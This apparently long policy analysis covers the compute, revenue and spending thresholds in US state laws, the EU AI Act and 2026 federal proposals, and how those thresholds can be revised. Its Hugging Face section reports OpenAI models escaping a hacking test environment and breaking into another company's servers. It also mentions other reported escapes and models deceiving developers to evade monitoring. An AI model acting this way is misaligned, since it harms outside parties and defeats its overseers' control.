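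The main weakness of a revenue test is that it misses a developer whose investors pay for a very large training run before it has sold anything. Such a company would not have to publish a safety framework or be audited in Illinois. Anthropic argued in its letter supporting SB 53 that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models. That is probably true of most start-ups, but revenue is a poor way to identify the exceptions. California's legislature seems to have known this. According to the text in AGORA, SB 53 includes a finding that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then require more legislation.

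The revenue test also lags behind a company's growth, because the laws use revenue from the previous calendar year. If a developer earns $200 million in 2026 and $600 million in 2027, the heavier duties begin only in January 2028. The developer could release several frontier models before then.

Still, revenue does well on the working group's practical criteria. A company knows its revenue for the previous year before it starts training, and accountants can check it. Counting affiliates also stops a large corporation from avoiding the heavier duties by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales.

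### A threshold below the largest models

In 2023 no public model had been trained with enough compute to reach the threshold. By the time Newsom signed SB 53, xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were at more than four times the threshold, by Epoch AI's estimates, so it no longer gave early warning of a new generation of models. This matters less for SB 53 than it would have for the order, because a law about publishing safety information needs some existing models to apply to.

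But many of the best models were still below the threshold. The committee's September analysis gives OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 as examples of modern frontier models. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list put none of them above 10^26, though it had no figure for o3. The legislature's definition of "frontier model" therefore probably excluded most of the committee's examples.

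### Which companies the laws cover

No state is known to have published a list of covered companies. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. Anthropic wrote in its letter that SB 53 would formalize practices it already followed and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar ones. This suggests that Anthropic expected the law to cover all four companies, but the letter doesn't give any company's training compute.

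All four companies, counting their affiliates, easily pass the revenue test. The doubt is about compute:

- **xAI** has the strongest public evidence, thanks to the estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4. It should also count as a large frontier developer, since the revenue of other companies under Elon Musk's control counts towards the $500 million.
- **Anthropic** is less certain, because Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. The company has since said that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 operations, but one model above the threshold would be enough.
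- **OpenAI** may have crossed the threshold with GPT-4.5, for which the evidence conflicts.
- **Google, Microsoft and Meta** can afford runs of this size, but Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had no model from any of them above 10^26.

Any of these companies could also qualify through a model it has never released, because starting a large enough training run makes a company a frontier developer. The laws therefore probably cover most of the leading American developers, but outsiders can't confirm this for each one. The disclosure statements due in New York and Illinois from January 2027 should give officials a better idea of which companies are covered, but each company will first have to decide for itself whether it is, an arrangement the California working group had warned about.

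## Who may change a threshold, and how

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date, so most of the laws and bills that use one also say who may change it. This may be a cabinet secretary, the European Commission, a state agency, an attorney general or only the legislature. No government appears to have used such a clause to change a threshold. American state laws still use the 10^26 that Biden chose in October 2023, and in July 2026 the EU still used the 10^25 that negotiators agreed in December 2023.

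### The executive order and the AI Act

Executive Order 14110 required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them "as needed on a regular basis". The secretary had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, but didn't need their approval. The order set no criteria or timetable for changes. Of all the clauses, this one probably allowed the fastest changes on paper, but Commerce proposed in September 2024 to keep the threshold at 10^26, and Trump revoked the order four months later.

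In the EU, the Commission can change the thresholds by delegated act, a regulation it adopts under authority from an existing law. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*, it "shall" amend them when necessary for them to reflect the state of the art. The article lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons, but does not specify whether to raise or lower the number. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while more efficient hardware is mainly a reason to raise it.

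The Commission has to consult experts from the member states before it adopts a delegated act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three months. A new threshold could therefore take effect three to six months after the Commission adopts it, not counting the time needed to draft it.

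The Commission's delegated acts can add to or amend only the "non-essential" parts of a law, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Article 51 clearly allows the Commission to amend the 10^25 figure, and the Commission may also add benchmarks and indicators. Abolishing the compute presumption altogether would probably require new legislation.

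### SB 1047 and the AI Diffusion rule

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required yearly updates to both the 10^26 threshold and the separate one for fine-tuning. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the state's Government Operations Agency would have had to make these updates by regulation, the first by January 1, 2027. The updated definition would have had to apply to models that posed a significant risk of critical harm. If the agency had missed the deadline, the original numbers would have stayed in force.

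The agency had to consider similar federal thresholds, input from stakeholders, and the compute used to train any covered models found reasonably likely to cause critical harm. The last factor would have been one-sided because it left out models that were not covered. A dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would have been a strong reason to lower the threshold, but it would not have counted under this factor.

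A new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve each regulation. The governor would have appointed five of its nine members, including one from the AI industry, one from the open-source community and a specialist in AI safety. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would have chosen two each. No member could have had a financial interest in a company the board regulated, so the industry member could hardly have come from a leading developer.

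The Commerce Department's AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 placed export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted those less powerful than the best model with openly published weights. The exemption would have widened automatically as open models improved, much as a frontier-relative threshold moves with the largest training run. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

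### How SB 53 lost its strongest version

For much of the summer of 2025, SB 53 had a stronger revision clause than the one California enacted. The July text, included in an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have let the Attorney General adopt regulations by January 1, 2027, and annually after that, to redefine "large developer", the bill's term for a company it covered. The new definition would have replaced the statutory one, including its 10^26 threshold, and could also have used other measures, such as a model's capabilities or a developer's finances. The agency under SB 1047 could only have reset the amounts of compute.

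The Attorney General could update the definition, but it had to apply to "well-resourced large developers at the frontier". If the Attorney General concluded that poorer companies, or ones well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the office could not cover them itself and had to send the legislature a proposal. The yearly update was also optional. The committee's commentary describes it as a requirement, but the bill uses the word "may".

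In support of the clause, the committee argued that more efficient training could reduce the compute needed for a catastrophic model, and that compute might not remain the best proxy for risk. Governor Newsom's working group had recommended that lawmakers be able to update the numbers and "change the metrics altogether". Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, argued that the clause followed this advice.

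The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups agreed that the law needed to adapt, but objected to who would adapt it. They argued that a body without expertise in the subject should not redefine the law's scope without adequate public input or legislative oversight. They also wrote that because the Attorney General "may" adopt regulations every year, nobody had to examine the evidence every year, and the Attorney General could just as easily act every five years. They suggested that a yearly review by a legislative committee would arguably be better, but did not endorse one. They also complained that the Attorney General could adjust the definition only among large, rich developers, whatever the evidence showed about small ones.

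The trade groups called the power potentially "unfettered or unchecked". That was an overstatement, given those limits and the public comment period that California requires for new regulations. Their point about expertise was fairer. The Attorney General would also have both decided which companies the law covered and enforced it against them in court.

On September 5, Wiener amended the bill to remove the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes this change, among others, to opposition concerns. The amended bill instead requires the California Department of Technology to send the legislature an annual report with non-binding recommendations.

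The difference matters most for capable models trained with less than 10^26 operations. A rich company at the frontier would probably have met the July bill's limits however much compute it used, so the Attorney General could have brought it under the law by regulation. California now needs a new statute to do that. The enacted clause is stronger in one respect, because it requires the department to review the definitions every year.

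### What the department must weigh

The department reviews three definitions: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It can therefore recommend changes to the $500 million revenue test as well as to the compute threshold. Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* gives the five factors it must take into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards or in federal law, guidance or regulations;
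- input from stakeholders, including academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies;
- how early a developer can tell whether the law covers it, ideally before training or deployment;
- how complex it is to work out whether a company or model is covered, with a preference for simpler tests;
- whether people outside the company can verify the answer.

These are nearly the same factors that the July bill gave the Attorney General. One addition is that the department must align with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as this is consistent with the purposes of SB 53. The list does not mention New York or Illinois, although the three states' definitions would no longer match if California alone changed its own.

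The five factors do not include how dangerous a model is, although the definitions must also reflect technological developments and scientific literature. The factors on timing, simplicity and verification favor a number such as compute or revenue over capability tests. A department that followed them closely might well keep a compute threshold and argue only about its level.

The California Department of Technology may also have trouble learning how much compute recent models used. It collected public input through an online form until June 1, 2026, but told people not to include confidential or proprietary information and said it might publish every response with the sender's name. Developers that keep their compute totals secret were unlikely to reveal them in the form.

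California's register of agency reports showed nothing filed under *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* as of August 7, 2026, almost five months before the first report is due.

### New York, Illinois and the clauses compared

The committee's September analysis notes that New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, had no comparable clause for revising its definitions. The amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also set the threshold at 10^26 in the statute itself, and neither appears to let an agency change it. The legislatures can still revise the definitions themselves, as New York's did in the March 2026 amendments.

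| Law or bill | Who can change the number | Grounds | Timing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Secretary of Commerce | None stated | "Regular" updates | Number unchanged, order revoked |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | State of the art | When necessary | Still 10^25 in July 2026 |
| SB 1047 (2024) | State agency, with a board's approval | Significant risk of critical harm | Yearly from 2027 | Vetoed |
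| AI Diffusion rule (January 2025) | Commerce, though the exemption moved by itself | Power of the best open model | As open models improved | Rescission announced in May 2025 |
| SB 53, July 2025 version | Attorney General | Technology, science and standards | Yearly, but optional | Removed in September 2025 |
| SB 53 as enacted (2025) | Legislature, advised by a department | Same, for the department's advice | Yearly report from 2027 | No report filed by August 7, 2026 |
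| RAISE Act and SB 315 (2025 and 2026) | Legislature | None stated | None set | Still 10^26 |

### The Commission's work on 10^25

The Commission has come closest to changing a threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), a journalist at the regulatory news service MLex, reported in July that it would brief member states on September 18 about its plan to update the number. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was among the experts who supported a revision. The Commission preferred to keep the update separate from its broader effort to simplify EU digital rules.

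Another argument for a higher threshold comes from the people who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the rules on systemic risk. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 already included 12 developers, so there was little room for more. However, raising the threshold to 10^26 would have excluded most of the 33 models on that list. Only two had estimates above 10^26, though eight had no estimate.

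The Commission could make up for a higher threshold by individually designating capable models that fall below it. But *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in February 2026 on an internal document that gave low priority to new rules on the criteria for designation. LexisNexis' headline about the same document lists a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, which suggests that work on the threshold continued. Its summary says it was unclear whether the low-priority items would have to wait until after 2026.

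*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to an update by April. The EU then amended the AI Act itself through the Digital Omnibus on AI, but the consolidated text of July 27, 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25. By then the Commission had held the power to change the number for almost two years.

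### Arguments for and against delegation

Speed is the main argument for letting an agency decide. Suppose California's legislature acts on the department's first report and passes a new threshold in 2027. State laws normally take effect on the January 1 after the governor signs them, so the threshold would apply from January 2028, 19 months after the department stopped taking public input. Over those 19 months, the largest training run would become about 13 times bigger if it grows fivefold a year, and the compute needed for a given capability would fall to about a fifth if it halves every eight months. An agency with the power to issue regulations could use newer evidence and correct a mistake the following year.

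An agency can also employ people who understand the subject and receive information that companies won't publish. According to the European Commission, the scientific panel that advises the EU's AI Office has expertise in fields including capability evaluation and compute measurement. A legislature can hold hearings, but few of its members will know whether the compute used to generate synthetic data should count towards a threshold of 10^26 operations.

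So far the speed of delegation has been theoretical. Commerce had almost 15 months to set a new number under the order and proposed keeping the old one. The Commission must act when necessary, but it decides when that is. Delegation removes the need for a new law, but officials still have to find the time, agree on a number and withstand pressure from people who want a different one.

One argument for a fixed threshold is predictability. Developers plan a training run months in advance, and some duties, such as writing SB 1047's safety protocol, apply before it begins. Suppose that bill had become law and the agency had lowered the threshold to 5 × 10^25 operations in 2027. A model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations in 2026 would have met the new definition, but its developer could no longer have written the protocol before training. The bill had no explicit exception for such models. Raising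 a threshold causes less trouble because it only removes duties.

Another argument is that elected legislators should decide whom a law covers. The threshold largely determines this, so an agency that can change it could extend a law about a few giant companies to hundreds without a legislative vote. The California trade groups raised this concern when they warned against giving away legislative authority. A regulator may also be pressed to narrow the law, as the Commission was by France and Germany. A fixed threshold protects against both expansion and narrowing by a regulator, but better algorithms and cheaper chips still change what it covers.

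The July version of SB 53 was a reasonable compromise. It let an official adjust which rich frontier developers the definition covered, but only the legislature could extend it to smaller developers. It would have been better if it had also required a review of the evidence and a notice period before a lower threshold took effect.

Every revision clause that sets a schedule calls for a review once a year, whereas Heim and Koessler suggest one every couple of months. California's clause also gives no power to act on the result. Frequent reviews need not make the law unpredictable, because most could end with no change, and a regulator that published its reasons each time would give developers some warning of later changes.

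## 2026: capable models trained below 10^26

On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability. A fixed threshold can go out of date as better methods let developers build very capable models below it, and Anthropic, which knows its own training-compute totals, was confirming that this had happened. Five months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems during a test, and California decided that SB 53 did not require a report.

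### What Anthropic disclosed

Some of the models were trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, according to IT之家's summary of the post. McCandlish attributes much of AI's recent improvement to better algorithms. He expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the algorithm research, even if training runs hardly grow. He still considers compute essential, but thinks regulators should also look at what models can do and how much AI is accelerating research.

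McCandlish gave no figure for any particular model and did not explain in detail how Anthropic counts. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, that McCandlish later said the totals include reinforcement learning and other post-training. This rules out the simplest explanation, that Anthropic had counted only the main run. It is still unclear whether the totals include the computation used to generate synthetic training data, which the European Commission counts if the data are private.

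The word "most" also allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same thread, thinks Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models may well have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that Opus 5.5 probably was too. He guesses that several versions of Opus 4, and possibly Opus 5.0, were trained with less. If he is right, SB 53 covers Anthropic because of its larger models but doesn't require a report on a new Opus model below 10^26.

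Anthropic has reasons to advertise its efficiency. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says the company had just gone public at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. Investors like low training costs, but a listed company takes a legal risk if it misstates those costs. McCandlish also used the disclosure to argue for a lower threshold, which he expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. The claim is therefore probably true, but it covers only one company. McCandlish said Anthropic can't see other developers' training data, so his belief that it trains more efficiently than they do is partly a guess.

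### Why outside estimates were too high

Outsiders have to work backwards from whatever they can observe. Nesov's estimates rely partly on the profit Anthropic probably makes when it runs a model for customers, which suggests how many parameters the model uses for each token. He then assumes a ratio of training tokens to parameters. For the Opus 4 models he had guessed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens for each of them, or 78 trillion tokens in all. By the rule of thumb, that gives:

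6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13) ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

After McCandlish's post, Nesov lowered his guesses to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each, or 27 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The estimate fell from three times the American threshold to about three quarters of it, although the parameter count fell by less than a third. An error in the parameter count affects the compute estimate twice, because the number of tokens is a multiple of the parameter count. Nesov chose the new values to fit the disclosure, so they don't independently confirm it.

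Number formats add to the uncertainty. Nesov had assumed that Anthropic trained Opus 4 with 8-bit arithmetic, but now thinks it used 16-bit, which is about half as fast. Someone who knows exactly how many chips a company used and for how long, but not the number format, can still be wrong about the number of operations by a factor of two.

Other estimates are higher. Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26, and Nesov discusses a figure of 3 × 10^26 for Claude Fable 5.0. His highest current guess, about 1.5 × 10^27, is for an Anthropic model whose pre-training the company has delayed until January 2027. These estimates are consistent with McCandlish's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below the line, but they suggest that developers are still training some models well above it.

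All of these figures are below the long-run trend. If training compute had grown fivefold a year from GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations in March 2023, the largest models would have reached about 2.6 × 10^27 by March 2026. Most Claude models used less than a twenty-fifth of that. Better algorithms could explain why they remained competitive. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, 10^26 operations in 2026 achieve as much as 2.3 × 10^27 would have three years earlier, which is close to the trend figure.

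### More capability without a larger run

For several years, developers improved language models mainly by making pre-training runs bigger. Caputo (2025) points out that this suited regulators, who could see which companies were scaling up and roughly predict what kind of advance to expect. Reinforcement learning has weakened the link between the size of a pre-training run and the capability of the resulting model.

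Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published evidence of this on the same day as McCandlish's post. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pre-training loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the losses of several OpenAI models alongside their scores on a capability index called AECI:

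| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss, as expected from a much larger pre-training run, and scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o. The reasoning model o1 has the same loss as GPT-4o, presumably because OpenAI started from the same or a very similar pre-trained model, but it scores 15.5 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller version of the same effect. Their losses are nearly equal, but their scores rise from 130 to 140, the same gain as from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. Losses can't be compared between the two companies, because each measures loss on its own code.

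These figures don't give the compute used for reinforcement learning, so they can't show that o3 used less total training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI did estimate that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, about six months after GPT-4.5, used less training compute than GPT-4.5 despite being the better model. It attributed this to OpenAI putting more effort into post-training a smaller model instead of repeating a very large pre-training run. Epoch AI thought GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

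A developer can do a lot of reinforcement learning and stay below 10^26. If pre-training takes 6 × 10^25 operations, the developer can use another 4 × 10^25 before the model crosses the threshold. Those remaining operations are about 12 times the compute that DeepSeek used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3.

Better pre-training methods have a similar effect. Nesov guesses that methods that became available in 2026 let a developer achieve about three times as much with the same compute. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, a developer using these methods could match it with 10^26. One more small improvement would put an equally capable model below the American threshold.

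Some of the smaller models may also have been trained on the outputs of larger ones. Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 may have been partly distilled from Mythos 5 in this way. Anthropic presumably did not count the compute used to train Mythos towards Opus, and the European Commission wouldn't require it to. In that case, some of the models below 10^26 may depend on a model above it, and a company without a larger model to distill from might need more compute to match them. This is speculation about one model, but it is a reason not to assume that any company could now reach the frontier with 10^26 operations.

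Developers can also use more compute when a model answers a question. By the rule of thumb, a model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token. A short answer of 500 tokens therefore takes about 10^14 operations, and an answer with 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 10^16. None of this compute counts towards a training threshold.

One reason to keep a model small is that smaller models take less compute to run. Each token takes three times as many operations in training as in use, so running a model has taken as much compute as training it once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. By Nesov's revised estimate for Opus 4, that point comes at about 81 trillion tokens. A company with many customers can therefore save a lot of compute by improving a medium-sized model instead of training a much larger one.

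The LessWrong thread is mostly about what this means for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. backslashN worries that unmonitored developers may soon have enough compute to train dangerous models, or may already. Nesov answers that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. The worry seems justified for hardware thresholds like the one in Executive Order 14110, which covered only clusters much larger than those needed for a run of 10^26 operations.

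### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when they got out of the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. KQED reports that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. OpenAI said the incident showed a need for better alignment, stronger protections during cybersecurity tests and closer monitoring of internal testing.

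OpenAI disclosed the breach itself. According to Mission Local, it also gave outside investigators access, but they agreed not to examine whether the company had acted appropriately on what it knew and when. OpenAI therefore largely controlled what the public learned about the incident. In August the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

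Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state found the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. "Threshold" here could refer to the type of event or to the model's training compute, because whether an event is a "critical safety incident" under SB 53 depends on both what happened and whether the model involved was above 10^26 operations.

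### Two conditions for a report

The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the Institute for Law & AI points out that three of them require actual harm. The New York and Illinois laws define the term in the same way. The law firm O'Melveny summarizes the California definition. The table compares each kind of incident with what is publicly known about the breach.

| Kind of incident | Harm required | The Hugging Face breach |
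|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them | Death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| A catastrophic risk materializes | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Far below this level |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no known injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the behavior must increase catastrophic risk | Unclear |

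Only the last row is open to much argument. It excludes behavior that an evaluation was designed to produce, and the breach began in an evaluation. But OpenAI designed that evaluation to test hacking and did not ask the models to escape, so one could argue that the exclusion covers only what the models did inside the test. Someone would still have to show that the models deceived OpenAI, since escaping from a badly secured environment is not necessarily deception. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that it is "far from clear" whether the breach was reportable.

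California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The statement is about the type of incident and does not mention the models' training compute.

According to IT之家's summary, McCandlish wrote instead that the incident fell outside the law because the law relies on the 10^26 threshold. All four kinds of reportable incident involve a frontier model, so a model below the threshold can't cause one, even if its developer has trained other models above 10^26. But OpenAI is not known to have published the training compute of the models in the test, and McCandlish has no direct access to it, so his statement must rest on other sources.

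The definition of an incident probably excluded the breach regardless of the compute threshold. Even if the models had been trained with 10^27 operations, OpenAI would have had no clear duty to report, because nobody was hurt. The threshold may also have excluded the breach. Lowering it to 10^25 without changing the definition would probably not have made OpenAI report the breach, and broadening the definition alone would not have worked if the models were below 10^26.

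SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, might have done better on the first condition. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that the veto was a mistake. SB 1047 would have required reports of incidents that made a critical harm more likely, even if no harm followed, including cases where a model acted on its own without a user's request. That description fits an escape from a test environment fairly well. But SB 1047 also applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and added a cost condition, so it too would have missed the breach if the models were below the compute threshold.

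California's legislature foresaw part of the problem. SB 53's finding about the future risks of smaller companies' models also mentions models "behind the frontier", according to the text in AGORA. The legislature assumed that a model below the threshold would be either old or weak, but the models in McCandlish's disclosure were at the frontier when Anthropic released them.

The state had other ways to get information. California's attorney general later subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents involving its models (CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). A subpoena can cover events that no reporting law does, but officials have to hear about those events first. SB 53 was supposed to provide that notice. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should carry out the law, describes the law as a way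 to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy and recommends ensuring that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### California's November 2026 report

On November 18, 2026, Governor Newsom announced a report from the state's Government Operations Agency, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Newsom had convened four experts to advise on it: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The agency also consulted the Office of Emergency Services. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) cites as background dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems, and companies' efforts to use AI to build new AI.

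The announcement summarizes three sets of recommendations. California would set minimum standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of safety incidents and keep verified plans for shutting their models down, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. The state would also gain the power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

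None of the three sets, as the announcement summarizes them, refers to an amount of training compute. Wider incident reporting would address the reason the Office of Emergency Services gave for excluding the Hugging Face breach. It would still miss models below 10^26 if the new rules kept SB 53's definition of a frontier model. Standards for "all AI companies" would cover the developers of those models if the legislature took the phrase literally, but also thousands of small businesses that have never trained a large model. A bill would therefore probably need some measure of size or capability to decide who has to pay for independent testing.

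The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them. The November report is separate from the California Department of Technology's annual review of SB 53's definitions, which include the 10^26 threshold.

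## 2026: proposals to lower, raise or replace the line

In 2026, federal lawmakers and AI companies proposed several ways to decide which models to regulate. Two House bills kept the states' threshold of 10^26 operations. Anthropic wanted to lower it to 10^25 and cover only large developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, said this would still eventually burden start-ups. An executive order relied on classified tests of hacking ability, and OpenAI suggested measuring how well a model predicts text.

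### The House bills

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It defines a frontier model almost as California does, as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that, unlike California's law, the draft applies a revenue test to every frontier developer. A company with revenue of $50 million or less in the previous calendar year would not count as one, however large its models. The heavier duties start above $500 million in revenue, as in the state laws.

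The same two representatives and four colleagues introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on July 23. It keeps the 10^26 threshold but sorts developers differently:

| Tier | Conditions | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly independent audit |
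| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Have a licensed outside organization continually assess whether it reduces risks enough |

The spending test counts training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, including spending by affiliates. A developer's status can change on the first day of any month, so the bill would cover a fast-growing company sooner than the state laws, which use the previous calendar year's revenue.

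Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, said the bill covers only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That description fits the upper tiers, but the July bill dropped the $50 million minimum for the lowest tier, so a start-up with no revenue would have to publish reports if it trained a model above 10^26 operations. Few such start-ups can afford a run of that size, which costs about $190 million.

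The bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The Under Secretary is supposed to choose the levels that best cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, taking account of more efficient algorithms and hardware. But more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, which the bill doesn't allow.

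The Under Secretary would review the thresholds at least every two years, and any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication. If the compute needed for a dangerous capability halves every eight months, a capability that required 10^26 operations when the law passed would require an eighth as much two years later. The Under Secretary could publish a finding that no increase in the thresholds was warranted, but only Congress could extend the law to models that reached the capability with that smaller amount of compute.

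States probably couldn't fill the gap. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill would stop them from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting obligations on AI developers for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. It names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, had objected to a similar provision in the June draft, saying it turned a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). A threshold that can only be raised makes that objection stronger.

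The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In September, Semafor reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing a separate bill, and that it was the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027. The senators had not released its text.

### Anthropic's case for 10^25

Anthropic supported the 10^26 threshold a year earlier. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, it called the number an acceptable starting point, but warned that some powerful models might not be covered. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for federal law that would cover a developer only if it meets two conditions:

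- it develops models that take more than 10^25 operations to train;
- it earns more than $500 million a year in revenue derived from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The framework says these conditions reflect the company's current understanding of what it takes to train a potentially dangerous model. It adds that the compute required may fall and that a capability-based threshold may later make sense. Anthropic disclosed in December that most of its 2026 Claude models used fewer than 10^26 operations. This supports the lower threshold, since a law that starts at 10^26 would leave out some frontier models.

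Anthropic's second condition can be met by either revenue or spending, so a laboratory that spends billions of its investors' money before it sells anything would meet it. A test based on revenue alone would miss that laboratory. The FRONTIER Act requires both revenue and spending, so the same laboratory would stay in the lowest tier.

The table applies the three proposals to invented companies. Revenue and spending are yearly and have been steady for three years.

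| Invented company and its largest model | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no revenue, $2 billion in AI spending, 3 × 10^26 operations | Not covered | Lowest tier | Covered |
| Start-up with $30 million in revenue, $40 million in AI spending, 2 × 10^25 operations | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Software company with $600 million in AI revenue, $200 million in AI spending, 2 × 10^25 operations | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
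| Retailer with $20 billion in revenue, little of it from AI, $250 million in AI spending, 1.2 × 10^26 operations | Heavier tier | Lowest tier | Not covered |
| Leading AI company with $10 billion in AI revenue, $8 billion in AI spending, 8 × 10^25 operations | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

The last row is the best argument for Anthropic's number. Neither House bill would cover one of the largest AI companies in the world if it had never started a training run above 10^26. This case is extreme because most companies that spend $8 billion a year on AI have probably trained at least one model above that line. A more likely problem is that a company is covered because of one large model while its other capable models are not. Anthropic's framework reduces this problem by requiring a risk report every six months on all the models a developer offers to outsiders, and on any substantially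 riskier ones it uses internally.

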